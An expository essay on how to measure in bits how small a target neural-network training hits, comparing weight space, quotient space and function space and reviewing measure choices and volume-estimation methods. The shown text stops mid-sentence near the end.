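# Measuring how small a target neural network training hits: weight space, quotient space or function space

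## What does it mean to say that training hits a small target?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Almost every random choice of weights gives a useless program, but training regularly finds weights that work, so people often describe it as hitting a small target.

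Describing training as hitting a small target matters in agent foundations, a branch of AI-safety theory that studies what agents, goals and optimization are. *Optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, the set of all conditions the system could be in. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition.

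A target is small relative to some larger set, and we can choose that set in several ways for a neural network. We can ask what share of all weight settings do as well as the one training found. Different weight settings often amount to the same program with its parts shuffled, so we can also merge these copies before taking the share. Or we can ignore the weights and ask what share of all possible behaviours would do as well.

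### Improbable results and robust convergence

The usual measure of optimization comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better and a rule that assigns sizes to sets of outcomes. Under that rule, the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved make up some fraction of the whole space. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction, so each additional bit halves the fraction. In an example from MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a process that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has achieved one of the top two, a fraction of 2/8, and so scores 2 bits.

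Yudkowsky interprets the result as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable an outcome this good would be without optimization. He also notes that the ordering cannot be chosen after the fact. Otherwise, someone could flip a coin thirty times, declare that some mind wanted exactly the resulting string, and count 30 bits of optimization. His answer is that a supposed preference must shorten the description of later observations by enough to offset the length of describing the preference itself. Training mostly avoids this problem because its ordering is specified in advance. As Altair (2023) notes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, numerical optimization ranks states by a loss function, and lower loss is better.

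Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from physical systems instead. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A growing tree is an example, because it still grows towards full size after losing a branch, and full-grown trees make up a tiny part of the possible arrangements of the same atoms. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where the balls come to rest.

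Two of Flint's other cases depend only on the size of the target. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, but the set of arrangements they end in is the same as the set they started in, so nothing has narrowed. The universe as a whole drifts towards maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already close to that state, so Flint concludes that it is not an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one. He does count a computer running gradient descent, the standard training method, as an optimizing system.

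The two accounts can disagree. Suppose the billiard balls come to rest in exactly the pattern somebody had written down beforehand. Yudkowsky's score is very high because the pattern was very improbable, but Flint still withholds the label because the table would not have recovered from a push. Flint himself says that he looks principally at robustness, and Yudkowsky at the improbability of the final configuration. Yudkowsky also divides by the size of the whole space, while Flint divides by the size of the basin. Finally, Yudkowsky's score rises smoothly with the quality of the outcome, whereas a configuration is either in Flint's target set or outside it.

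A review beneath Flint's post argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since any disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin leaves the tendency intact. This seems right for a system whose next state depends only on its present one. If so, Flint's definition depends largely on the words "larger" and "smaller". He proposes ways to grade robustness but no unit for how much smaller the target is. Both accounts therefore need a notion of size, but only Yudkowsky's gives a formula that uses one.

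### A network, its loss and its training

A network small enough to write out has one input *x* and two hidden units, the intermediate components that do the computing:

f(x) = a₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The four numbers a₁, w₁, a₂ and w₂ are the weights. If they are 1, 2, 3 and −1, the network outputs 2x for positive inputs and −3x for negative ones. Large networks have many layers of such units and millions or billions of weights.

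Training a network requires examples, each an input paired with the desired output. The training loss is the average error over those examples. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the version commonly used, estimates these rates of change from a small batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but is noisier.

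The starting weights are drawn at random, usually from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) drew initial weights from a bell curve with its tails cut off and trained the network until it first classified every training example correctly. They repeated this between ten thousand and a million times per experiment and recorded which function each run found. They discarded runs that failed to fit the data within a set number of steps. In Flint's vocabulary, zero training error is the target set here, and a discarded run began outside the basin of attraction, or at least did not reach the target set in time.

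Some writers on neural networks use "basin" for the low-loss region around a trained network. That region is more like Flint's target than his basin, which contains the starting points.

### Three spaces

Weight space is the set of all weight settings. It has one dimension per weight, so the toy network above has a four-dimensional weight space. Users care about the function, the rule that takes inputs to outputs. The parameter-function map sends each weight setting to the function the network computes with it. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) named the map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They point out that it matters because gradient descent searches among weights, and the map determines how that search translates into behaviour.

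The map sends many weight settings to the same function. Part of the overlap comes from symmetries, transformations of the weights that leave the function unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue them, and two are enough for the toy network:

- Permutation symmetry: swap two hidden units together with their weights, so that (1, 2, 3, −1) becomes (3, −1, 1, 2).
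- Rescaling symmetry: multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weight by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number, so that (1, 2, 3, −1) becomes (0.5, 4, 3, −1).

These three weight settings all compute the same f. A setting's orbit is the set of all settings that symmetries can turn it into. Treating each orbit as a single point gives the quotient space. The symmetries depend on the activation function. A tanh network, for example, has a sign-flip symmetry instead of the ReLU network's rescaling symmetry.

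Function space is the set of input-output functions. It can contain every possible function or only those the architecture can compute, which may be a far smaller set. Its definition must also specify which inputs the functions take. Mingard and colleagues use only the inputs in a given dataset, and count two networks as the same function if they give those inputs the same labels. With yes-or-no labels and ten test images, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions once the training labels are fixed, however many weights the network has.

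Different orbits can compute the same function, so the quotient space is not simply the set of functions the network can compute, as Dong and Cheng (2026) explain in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. If both hidden units have incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, the network computes 2 · ReLU(x). Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same function, but no swap or rescaling leads from one setting to the other, because rescaling never changes the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A unit with outgoing weight zero causes a similar problem, because its incoming weight can be anything without changing the function. Dong and Cheng exclude such weight settings as singular and build their quotient on the remaining, regular ones.

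The quotient space also depends on which transformations count as symmetries. If every one-to-one rearrangement of weight space that preserves the function counted, one could swap any two settings that compute the same function and leave everything else in place. All settings that compute the same function would then share an orbit, and the quotient space would be equivalent to the set of functions the network can compute. As Zhao and colleagues observe, the full group of loss-preserving transformations is hard to characterize, and in practice researchers work with specific, manageable families such as the two listed above. With those families, the quotient space lies between weight space and function space.

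### One formula, three inputs

In each of these spaces the calculation has the same form:

bits = −log₂(size of the target / size of the whole)

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes a definition that gives a one-in-a-million solution 19.9 bits, and asks what exactly a million random tries would be. For neural networks, a try can be a random draw of the weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes Guess & Check, an algorithm from earlier work that draws weights at random until it finds a network with loss below a threshold. The average number of draws it needs is one divided by the target's share of the initialization distribution, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that average.

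The formula takes a space, a target set and a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. For finitely many outcomes, the measure can be a count. Weight space is continuous and unbounded, so the fraction has no meaning until someone chooses a measure. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* goes further and holds that the relevant size is always a probability. The initialization distribution is an obvious candidate for the measure because it describes the network before training, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by the absence of optimization.

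The target needs as much care as the measure, because "the target of training" has at least three readings.

On the loosest reading, any network with low enough training loss will do. The person training the network usually means this, and it fits Yudkowsky's score directly: the target is everything at least as good as what training achieved. The loss compares outputs with desired outputs, so it is the same all along an orbit, as *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) notes, and indeed the same for any two settings that compute one function. The low-loss set therefore carries over from weight space to the other two spaces without cutting any orbit in half. (A penalty on the size of the weights, which many training recipes add to the loss, would spoil this, because rescaling changes the size of the weights.)

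A narrower reading takes the target to be one particular function, say the one that also labels unseen images correctly. The probabilities in Mingard and colleagues show how this relates to the looser target. Let P(S) be the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training set S, and P(f) the probability that they compute one given function f that fits it. By Bayes' rule, P(f) equals P(S) times the probability of f among random networks that fit. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

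bits for f = bits for fitting the data + bits for singling out f among the functions that fit

The last term can be very large. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the probability of a function, given that it fits the data, varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, and each hundred orders of magnitude is about 332 bits. Two people could agree on the network, the data and the measure and still report very different numbers, because one counts any good fit as success and the other counts only a specific function.

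On the strictest reading, the target is the exact weight setting where a run stopped. A single point has probability zero under a continuous distribution, which corresponds to infinitely many bits, so a usable definition needs some tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose include all the weight settings that can be reached from the trained network in a straight line without some cost passing a threshold. The cost can be the loss or the divergence between the two networks' outputs. Divergence is much more demanding because it excludes networks that do equally well in a different way. Using divergence and a tight threshold, they put the probability of drawing the small language model Pythia 31M from its own initialization distribution at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. This figure covers only one trained network and nearby networks that behave almost identically.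 The probability of drawing any equally good language model could be far larger.

The three readings look different in each space:

| Target | In weight space | In quotient space | In function space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network with low enough loss | All weight settings below the threshold | The same settings, with each orbit merged into a point | All functions that fit the data well enough |
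| One particular function | Every weight setting that computes it | One point or several | One point |
| One particular weight setting | One point | One point, its orbit | One point, the function it computes |

In function space the last two rows are the same, so a claim about one exact weight setting cannot be stated separately from a claim about its function.

The apparent size of a target can depend on the space in which it is measured. Suppose a model has only eight possible weight settings. Five compute function A, and functions B, C and D get one setting each. If the target is A, its share of the weight settings is 5/8, and training has done 0.68 bits of work. Its share of the functions is 1/4, which gives 2 bits. If the target is B, the answer is 3 bits among weight settings and 2 among functions. Counting functions instead of weight settings therefore makes A look harder to hit and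 B easier. This raises the question of whether the claim that training hits a small target also depends on the choice of space for real networks.

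## Does the number change because of the space or because of the measure placed on it?

In the model with eight weight settings, function A took 0.68 bits among weight settings and 2 bits among functions. That comparison moved from weight settings to functions, and it also replaced equal shares for the eight settings with equal shares for the four functions. If each function instead keeps the share of the weight settings that compute it, A has 5/8 of function space and B has 1/8. These shares give 0.68 bits and 3 bits, the same as in weight space, so the whole discrepancy came from changing the shares.

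The same is true of any network, and the proof is short.

### One probability in three spaces

A probability measure μ on weight space, such as the initialization distribution, induces a measure on function space through the parameter-function map F. The probability of a set of functions is the probability under μ of drawing weights that compute a function in that set. The map from each weight setting to its orbit induces a measure on the quotient space in the same way. Both are called pushforward measures. Sampling from them means drawing weights from μ and recording only the function, or only the orbit.

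Let A be the set of functions that count as success, and let the target in weight space contain every weight setting that computes a function in A.

1. In function space the target is A. By the definition of the pushforward, its size is the probability of drawing weights whose function is in A, or μ(F⁻¹(A)).
2. In weight space the target is the set F⁻¹(A), so its size is also μ(F⁻¹(A)).
3. In quotient space the target is the set of orbits whose weight settings compute a function in A. Symmetries leave the function unchanged, so each orbit lies either wholly inside F⁻¹(A) or wholly outside it. The weight settings on the target's orbits therefore make up F⁻¹(A) again, and the size is μ(F⁻¹(A)).

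The number of bits is the same in all three spaces. This holds for any architecture and for orbits defined by any family of symmetries that preserves the function.

The proof uses three assumptions, so the answers can differ in only three ways:

- Someone puts a fresh measure on the orbits or the functions instead of carrying μ over. Counting every function equally does this.
- The target is a single copy of a network without its symmetric copies. Merging the copies then enlarges the target, so the number of bits can fall on the way from weight space to function space but cannot rise.
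- The total size is infinite, as it is when ordinary volume measures weight space, so there is no fraction to carry over.

People often assume a measure without noticing. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that the intuition that optimization leads from a larger set to a smaller one tacitly assumes a uniform distribution. If the target had fewer configurations than the starting set but a higher probability, reaching it would be no achievement, since the system was likely to end up there anyway. Counting points also fails to distinguish sizes in a continuous space, because a tiny interval around the square root of two contains as many points as the whole positive number line.

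Flint's conclusion about the universe in *The ground of optimization* also relies on a measure. He argues that a randomly sampled configuration would almost certainly be close to maximum disorder. Sampling requires a distribution, but his definition of an optimizing system does not mention one.

### A unit with two weights

A threshold unit is small enough to check all this by hand. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs + if the sum is positive and − otherwise. This one has no bias, meaning no constant is added to the sum. For the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the sums are w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, so the unit's labels are the signs of those three numbers.

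Three inputs allow eight labelings, but the unit can produce only six. It cannot produce ++− or −−+, because two numbers with the same sign cannot have a sum with the opposite sign.

If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero (an isotropic Gaussian), every direction in the plane of weights is equally likely, so a labeling's probability is its share of the full circle. The labeling +++ requires both weights to be positive, which covers 90 of the 360 degrees and gives 1/4, or 2 bits. The labeling −++ requires a negative w₁ and a positive w₂ of larger magnitude, which covers the 45 degrees between 90° and 135° and gives 1/8, or 3 bits.

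Multiplying both weights by the same positive number is a symmetry because it leaves every sign unchanged. Its orbits are rays from the origin, so the quotient space is the circle of directions plus the origin, which has probability zero. The pushforward gives each arc a probability equal to its fraction of the circle. The labeling +++ therefore has probability 1/4, and −++ has probability 1/8, in weight space, quotient space and function space.

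Changing the measure does change these numbers:

| Labelings (probability of each one) | Equal spreads | Second weight's spread √3 times the first's | Six realizable labelings counted equally | All eight labelings counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ and −−− | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/6 (2.58 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| −++ and +−− | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/6 (2.58 bits) | 1/6 (2.58 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
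| −+− and +−+ | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/12 (3.58 bits) | 1/6 (2.58 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| ++− and −−+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 (3 bits) |

The column for unequal spreads is still calculated in weight space, but the standard deviation of the second weight is now √3 times that of the first. Dividing the second weight by √3 makes all directions equally likely again and moves the boundary where w₁ + w₂ = 0 from 135° to 150°. The pattern −++ then covers 60 degrees, so its probability rises from 1/8 to 1/6. Arc length on the original circle of directions would still give 1/8 for −++, because it is a new measure defined directly on the quotient and doesn't depend on the spreads of the weights.

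Counting the six realizable labelings equally is also a choice of weight distribution. If the two weights have equal spreads and a correlation of −1/2, each of the six labelings has probability 1/6. No distribution over the weights can match an equal count of all eight labelings, because that count gives a quarter of the total to the two labelings the unit cannot produce.

Changing the measure does not necessarily change the size of every target. Suppose the training set contains only (1,0), labelled −, and (0,1), labelled +. Both −++ and −+− fit these labels. Their combined probability is 1/4 whether or not the spreads are equal, so fitting the data takes 2 bits in both cases. Singling out −++ takes 1 more bit with equal spreads and 0.58 more with unequal ones.

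### Volume and entropy depend on coordinates

A measure that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another, so a uniform measure is not automatically neutral.

Suppose a model is f(x) = wx, with w between 0 and 1, and the target is every function with a slope below 1/4. Measured by length, the target is a quarter of the space, or 2 bits. The same functions can be written as f(x) = u²x, with u between 0 and 1. The slope is then below 1/4 whenever u is below 1/2, so the target is half the space, or 1 bit. Ordinary length, area and volume (Lebesgue measure) depend on coordinates in this way.

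Changing coordinates does not change a probability, provided that the density is transformed to match. If w is uniform on [0, 1], then u = √w has density 2u, and the area under that density from 0 to 1/2 is 1/4, which is also the probability that w is below 1/4. In general, transforming the density means multiplying it at each point by the factor that offsets the local stretching or shrinking of volume, so the probability of any given set of networks stays the same.

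If a programmer draws u uniformly, half of the networks meet the target before any training, compared with a quarter for a programmer who draws w uniformly. The two programmers have different odds of success even though their models can compute the same functions.

Entropy might appear to avoid the problem. It measures uncertainty about where a process will end up, so a stronger optimizer should leave less of it, and nobody needs to say how large the target is. This works when there are finitely many outcomes. For continuous ones the usual formula is differential entropy:

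h = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

If w is uniform between 0 and 1, its differential entropy is 0 bits. The same random draw, recorded as u = √w, has a differential entropy of about −0.28 bits. A negative uncertainty is hard to interpret, and this one comes only from the change of coordinates.

Relative entropy fixes both defects by averaging log₂(p/m), where m is a reference measure. The coordinate factors in p and m cancel, but someone has to choose m, so switching to entropy does not remove the need for a measure. If training leaves the networks distributed as m restricted to the target, the relative entropy is −log₂ m(target), the same number of bits the original formula gives under m.

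### Description length needs a reference too

Another approach measures description length instead of target size. johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, defines optimizing a system as reducing the average number of bits needed to describe its state in a fixed code. The code comes from a probability model M₂ and uses −log₂ P(x | M₂) bits for state x, so likely states get short descriptions. For example, if M₂ gives high probability to states of a building site that contain a house, turning the lumber there into a house shortens the description of the site.

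On a finite set of states, every utility function u corresponds to such a model:

P(x | M₂) ∝ exp(α · u(x))

Here α can be any positive number. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing expected description length. M₂ takes the place of the measure in Yudkowsky's formula, but it makes good outcomes probable. They are improbable under Yudkowsky's measure because it describes the world without optimization.

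The number of bits isn't definite, because it depends on a free choice of α. If −++ has a utility of 1, the other five realizable labelings have a utility of 0, and probability doubles with each unit of utility, then moving to −++ from any other labeling saves 1 bit. Multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves the preferences unchanged, but the same move then saves 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that the extra bits are just the extra units of utility and scale with them. If utility is minus the training loss, the bits saved are the fall in loss multiplied by an arbitrary constant, which doesn't measure how rare networks with such a low loss are.

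In the comments, a reader imagines someone who is content with three quarters of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of the world. Satisfying that person narrows the world from 100 bits to 99.58, and the reader considers it a defect that the reduction is so small. johnswentworth replies that it is a feature, because a large target is easy to hit. That seems right, but the 0.42-bit figure comes from comparing a code for all states with a code for only the acceptable ones. The code for all states gives each state the same length, which is equivalent to placing a uniform measure on them.

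In continuous spaces, the number of bits again depends on the coordinates, because equal precision in w is not equal precision in u. Precision matters because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits to describe. As johnswentworth explains, information theorists therefore describe it only to some precision dx and measure everything relative to that.

### Adding dimensions that do nothing

A commenter on Flint's post raises a more basic objection, that any system can be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer by adding dummy dimensions that its dynamics set to zero. Each added dimension enlarges the set of starting points while the target stays the same size. In the commenter's more ordinary example, a program that keeps setting a variable to 0 scores 8 bits if the variable is 8-bit and 64 if it is 64-bit. The commenter considers choosing the simplest adequate space but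 expects that different observers would still disagree.

For neural networks, whether the objection applies depends on what the target includes. Suppose the threshold unit stores a third number w₃ alongside its two weights but never uses it. If the target is the labeling +++, every value of w₃ is acceptable, so the probability is still 1/4, and it would stay 1/4 with a million unused weights. The same reply works for description length, because M₂ can be uniform over the added variables, which then add the same constant to every description.

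The number does grow if the target also specifies the unused weight. Suppose w₃ is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and success requires it to end within 0.01 of zero. That adds about 7 bits, and ten such weights add about 70. Training can produce this situation through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so moves unused weights towards zero. Someone who takes the trained weights as the target would count these bits as part of what training achieved, although the unused weights have no effect on what the network does.

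This reply does not help with the variable that a program sets to 0, because there the variable's value is the outcome. Under a uniform measure, the 64-bit result is rarer, but it seems wrong to suggest that it was harder to achieve, since bits do not measure difficulty. A comment beneath *How to measure optimisation power* compares finding a number that brings a sum to a given total with finding true-or-false values that give a logical formula a required result. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both. Subtraction solves the first immediately, but nobody knows an efficient general method for the second.

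### The odds before training

Researchers who tried to connect Flint's definition with expected utility theory doubt that the target has to be small. They argue that an arbitrary dynamical system has no canonical notion of size, and that probability is the most natural candidate. But if an optimizer is steering towards the target, the target is likely, and so it is not small by that measure.

The usual reply is to judge size by a default distribution, the one that would hold without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the default as what to expect if nobody acts, or if somebody takes a default action, and uses this distribution for the probability in Yudkowsky's formula. The sceptical researchers accept that this works when the optimizer's absence is one of the possibilities under consideration, but otherwise they see no principled way to say what the world would be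 like without it. They also find it odd to define an optimizing system by reference to a situation without one.

For training, the puzzle mostly disappears once we specify whether each probability applies before or after training. Let μ be the initialization distribution. Before training, the target has probability μ(target). After training, the probability that a network is in the target equals the probability that it started somewhere from which training reaches the target, which is μ(basin of attraction). (If training uses random batches, this probability is also averaged over them.) Suppose the target is the labeling −++ and training succeeds from 99% of starting points. The target then has probability 1/8 before training and 0.99 after it, without contradiction. In Flint's comparison between target and basin, measured with the same μ, the basin is about eight times as large as the target,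 or 2.99 bits, compared with 3 bits when the whole space is the reference.

The initialization distribution is an appealing default because removing the optimizer means running the program for zero steps, which anyone can do repeatedly. Most other systems have no such procedure. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the default is the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and the commenter holds that saying how much harder is already most of what a measure of optimization should provide.

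Another comment there objects that a default makes optimization depend on ignorance, since a person who wrote the algorithm knows where it will land and should not be surprised by the result. This objection largely doesn't apply to initialization, because the probabilities come from the program's random number generator. Someone who knows the seed can predict a particular draw, but the share of seeds that produce −++ is still 1/8.

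The initialization distribution is a less convincing stand-in for a world without optimization, because people choose how widely to spread the initial weights with training in mind. In the threshold unit, unequal spreads reduced the bits needed to specify −++ from 3 to 2.58 before any training. If somebody picked those spreads to make −++ more likely, that choice contributed 0.42 bits of optimization. Bits under the initialization distribution measure what training adds to a given setup and leave out whatever went into designing it.

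The default also fails outright when the starting weights are not fully random. Many training recipes set biases to exactly zero. Adding a bias b to the threshold unit makes the labeling ++− possible, for example with w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 1.5. But if b always starts at zero, that labeling has probability zero under the initialization distribution, so it scores infinitely many bits even if a small change to the bias is enough to reach it. Fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network's weights, is a more extreme case. When all the weights start at one fixed point, a target scores zero if the network already meets it and infinity otherwise.

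A default action can avoid these infinities. Instead of taking no steps, the program could take as many steps as training does, but in random directions. The bias would then spread out from zero, giving ++− a positive probability. The other numbers would change too, even in the original unit without a bias. If the steps were equally large on average in every direction, a long enough random walk would make the spreads of its two weights nearly equal, and the probability of −++ would fall from 1/6 back towards 1/8. Its negative log probability would rise from 2.58 bits towards 3, even though the unit, target and space stayed the same.

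## How small is the target in weight space?

Ordinary volume cannot measure how small a target is in weight space, because the whole space has infinite volume. The low-loss region usually does too, so the fraction of the space it fills is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

### Why low-loss regions have infinite volume

Even a network with one hidden unit can have a target of infinite area in weight space. Let f(x) = a · ReLU(wx), and count the network as a success if w is positive and the slope aw is between 0.9 and 1.1. For each positive w, the acceptable values of a form an interval of length 0.2/w. These intervals get shorter as w grows, but the target's area between w = 1 and w = W is 0.2 · ln W, which grows without limit as W increases. The cause is the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying w by a positive constant and dividing a by the same constant leaves f unchanged, so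 the target extends to infinity along the curves where aw is constant.

If each weight has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same target has a probability of about 0.013, or 6.2 bits. The target extends to arbitrarily large weights, but these are so rare that they add almost nothing to its probability.

Some weights have no effect. Scherlis and Belrose compared networks on handwritten digits and found that several pixels are never used in those images. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value, and a single such weight makes the volume infinite.

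A common shortcut treats the loss around a trained network as a many-dimensional bowl. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the curvatures. *Hessian and Basin volume* explains that this formula fails when a curvature is zero, and that adding a constant to every curvature fixes it. But the result then depends partly on the constant. Halving it widens the ellipsoid by a factor of √2 in every flat direction, which reduces the number of bits needed to specify the region by half a bit per flat direction, or 500,000 bits for a network with a million flat directions. Measuring volume under the initialization distribution also gives a finite answer, and the person training the network has already chosen that distribution.

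### Measuring the region around one network

Guess & Check needs about 2ᵇ draws to hit a target of b bits, so even a 50-bit target would take around 10¹⁵ draws. Scherlis and Belrose therefore start from a network that training has already found and estimate the size of the region around it:

1. Take the trained weights as the anchor.
2. Choose a cost and a tolerance. Their usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a network's predicted probabilities differ from the anchor's. Their usual tolerance is 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the anchor gives two words a probability of 50% each, a network that gives them 57% and 43% is about 0.01 nats away.
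3. Pick a random direction in weight space, move away from the anchor along it, and find the distance r at which the cost reaches the tolerance.
4. Repeat for many directions and combine the distances.

The method searches only along straight lines from the anchor, so the region it finds is star-shaped and leaves out networks on the far side of a high-loss ridge, even if they behave identically to the anchor.

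In two dimensions, a disc has area πr², and a region whose radius varies with direction has area π times the average of r². The formula for n weights has the same form:

volume = (volume of the unit ball in n dimensions) × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the training loss. Scherlis and Belrose prefer KL divergence, partly because it is always at its minimum, zero, at the anchor, whereas training often stops at a point that doesn't minimize the loss. KL divergence also produces more compact regions and doesn't require correct labels.

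### Why random directions miss most of the volume

The formula is exact, but an average over a practical number of directions is usually far too low. Consider an ellipsoid in a thousand dimensions that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. A random direction has a small component along every axis, so it reaches the boundary after only about 1.407 units because of the 500 short axes. Raising 1.407 to the thousandth power gives roughly 10¹⁴⁸, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small.

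An average over infinitely many directions would be correct, but nearly all of it would come from directions too rare to appear in any feasible sample. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that, for real networks, the sampled average is too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

In practice, the method errs almost entirely by understating volume, and so overstating bits. Markov's inequality implies that an estimate of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of k. An overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude would barely matter at this scale, and its probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger volume is therefore the better estimate.

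To find the long directions more often, Scherlis and Belrose use a preconditioner, a matrix that biases the random directions towards those in which the network seems less sensitive. A correction factor compensates for the uneven sampling. For the thousand-dimensional ellipsoid, the ideal preconditioner would stretch the long axes by √10 and shrink the short ones by the same factor, so that every direction would give exactly 10⁵⁰⁰.

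Nobody knows the ideal preconditioner for a real network, so they tried several approximations on a small one. Using the curvature along each weight gave much larger volumes than no preconditioner. So did using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps for each weight. To their surprise, the full matrix of curvatures, which also records how pairs of weights interact, hardly helped.

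The final step replaces ordinary volume with the initialization distribution. Let ρ be its density, θ the anchor and u a direction. Each direction now contributes

∫₀ʳ ρ(θ + su) · sⁿ⁻¹ ds

in place of rⁿ/n. The factor sⁿ⁻¹ accounts for the way a narrow cone widens as it leaves the anchor, and ρ makes distant weights count for less. A weight with no effect no longer makes the answer infinite, because the probabilities of all its values add up to 1.

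### Estimates for three trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to networks of very different sizes and measured KL divergence for each on examples held out from training.

| Network | Weights | Task | Examples for comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 4,810 | Recognizing handwritten digits | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto | 3.4 million | Sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 images |
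| Pythia 31M | About 30.5 million | Predicting text | 20 passages with 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words) |

Scherlis and Belrose sampled 3,000 directions on the digits network, and the combined estimate was almost equal to the largest single sample, so one direction largely determined the result. On ConvNeXt, a single outlier raised the estimate made without a preconditioner nearly to the level of most samples taken with a preconditioner. We would expect this pattern if rare directions hold most of the volume, and it suggests that the true volumes may be larger still. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

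They also followed Pythia 31M through training. The volume of its neighbourhood dropped quickly at first and then fell smoothly, at a roughly exponential rate. They interpret the negative logarithm of the volume as a description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the network's behaviour, within the tolerance, to someone who knows only the initialization distribution. On that interpretation, the description gets longer as the network learns.

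A description length is not the same as the amount of optimization that training performed. The neighbourhood surrounds whichever network the run produced, so the target is chosen after the fact, as in Yudkowsky's example of thirty coin flips. An untrained network also has a neighbourhood, and a second random draw would land in it only if its predictions matched those of the first to within 0.01 nats. Some of the bits for a trained network could therefore reflect the difficulty of repeating any particular draw, rather than optimization by training.

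### Networks that fit the data but generalize badly

Comparing two networks of the same design avoids part of this problem. Huang and colleagues trained some networks normally and "poisoned" others by adding a second term to the loss. This term rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples, while the main term still rewarded right answers on the training set.

Huang and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers with a standard image classifier, ResNet-18. The normal and poisoned networks both classified every training image correctly, but on new images the normal networks were 97.1% accurate and the poisoned ones 28.2%. They measured how far they could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss reached 0.1. The regions around the normal networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the poisoned ones, a difference of about 33,000 bits.

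A small difference in radius can produce a gap that large. In another experiment, their ResNet-18 had 269,722 weights, and in that many dimensions a 9% difference in radius is enough to change the volume by 10,000 orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose found the same ordering with ConvNeXt. After training, the poisoned network had the smaller neighbourhood with or without a preconditioner, even when they measured divergence only on clean images. Earlier in training it had the larger one, probably because the poison slowed its learning. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on held-out images also diverged sharply from the loss on the poison examples.

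Later measurements showed that a network with a smaller region can generalize better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed that poisoned networks usually have smaller regions on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the training set were enough to make a noticeable difference. But they also compared a network trained on 60 MNIST images with one trained on 60,000, measuring both regions by the loss on the 60 images. The network trained on more data had the smaller region and generalized far better.

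Fan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in grokking, where accuracy on new examples jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. They extended training on an arithmetic task from 500 passes through the data to 5,000. The training loss barely changed and the volume shrank, while accuracy on new examples rose sharply. A small volume seems to mean that the network encodes a lot of specific information, which can be useful rules or memorized mistakes.

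In Fan and colleagues' image experiments, the largest radius they found for a plain network on MNIST was proportional to the number of training examples raised to the power −0.18. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the radius by about a third, which adds roughly 0.6 bits per weight. These estimates use ordinary volume and no preconditioner, so they use them to compare networks, not to measure absolute sizes. How much these differences in size explain which networks gradient descent finds is a separate question about training and architecture.

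### More bits than the weights can store

The estimate for Pythia 31M, one in 10 to the power of 360 million, works out at about 39 bits for each weight:

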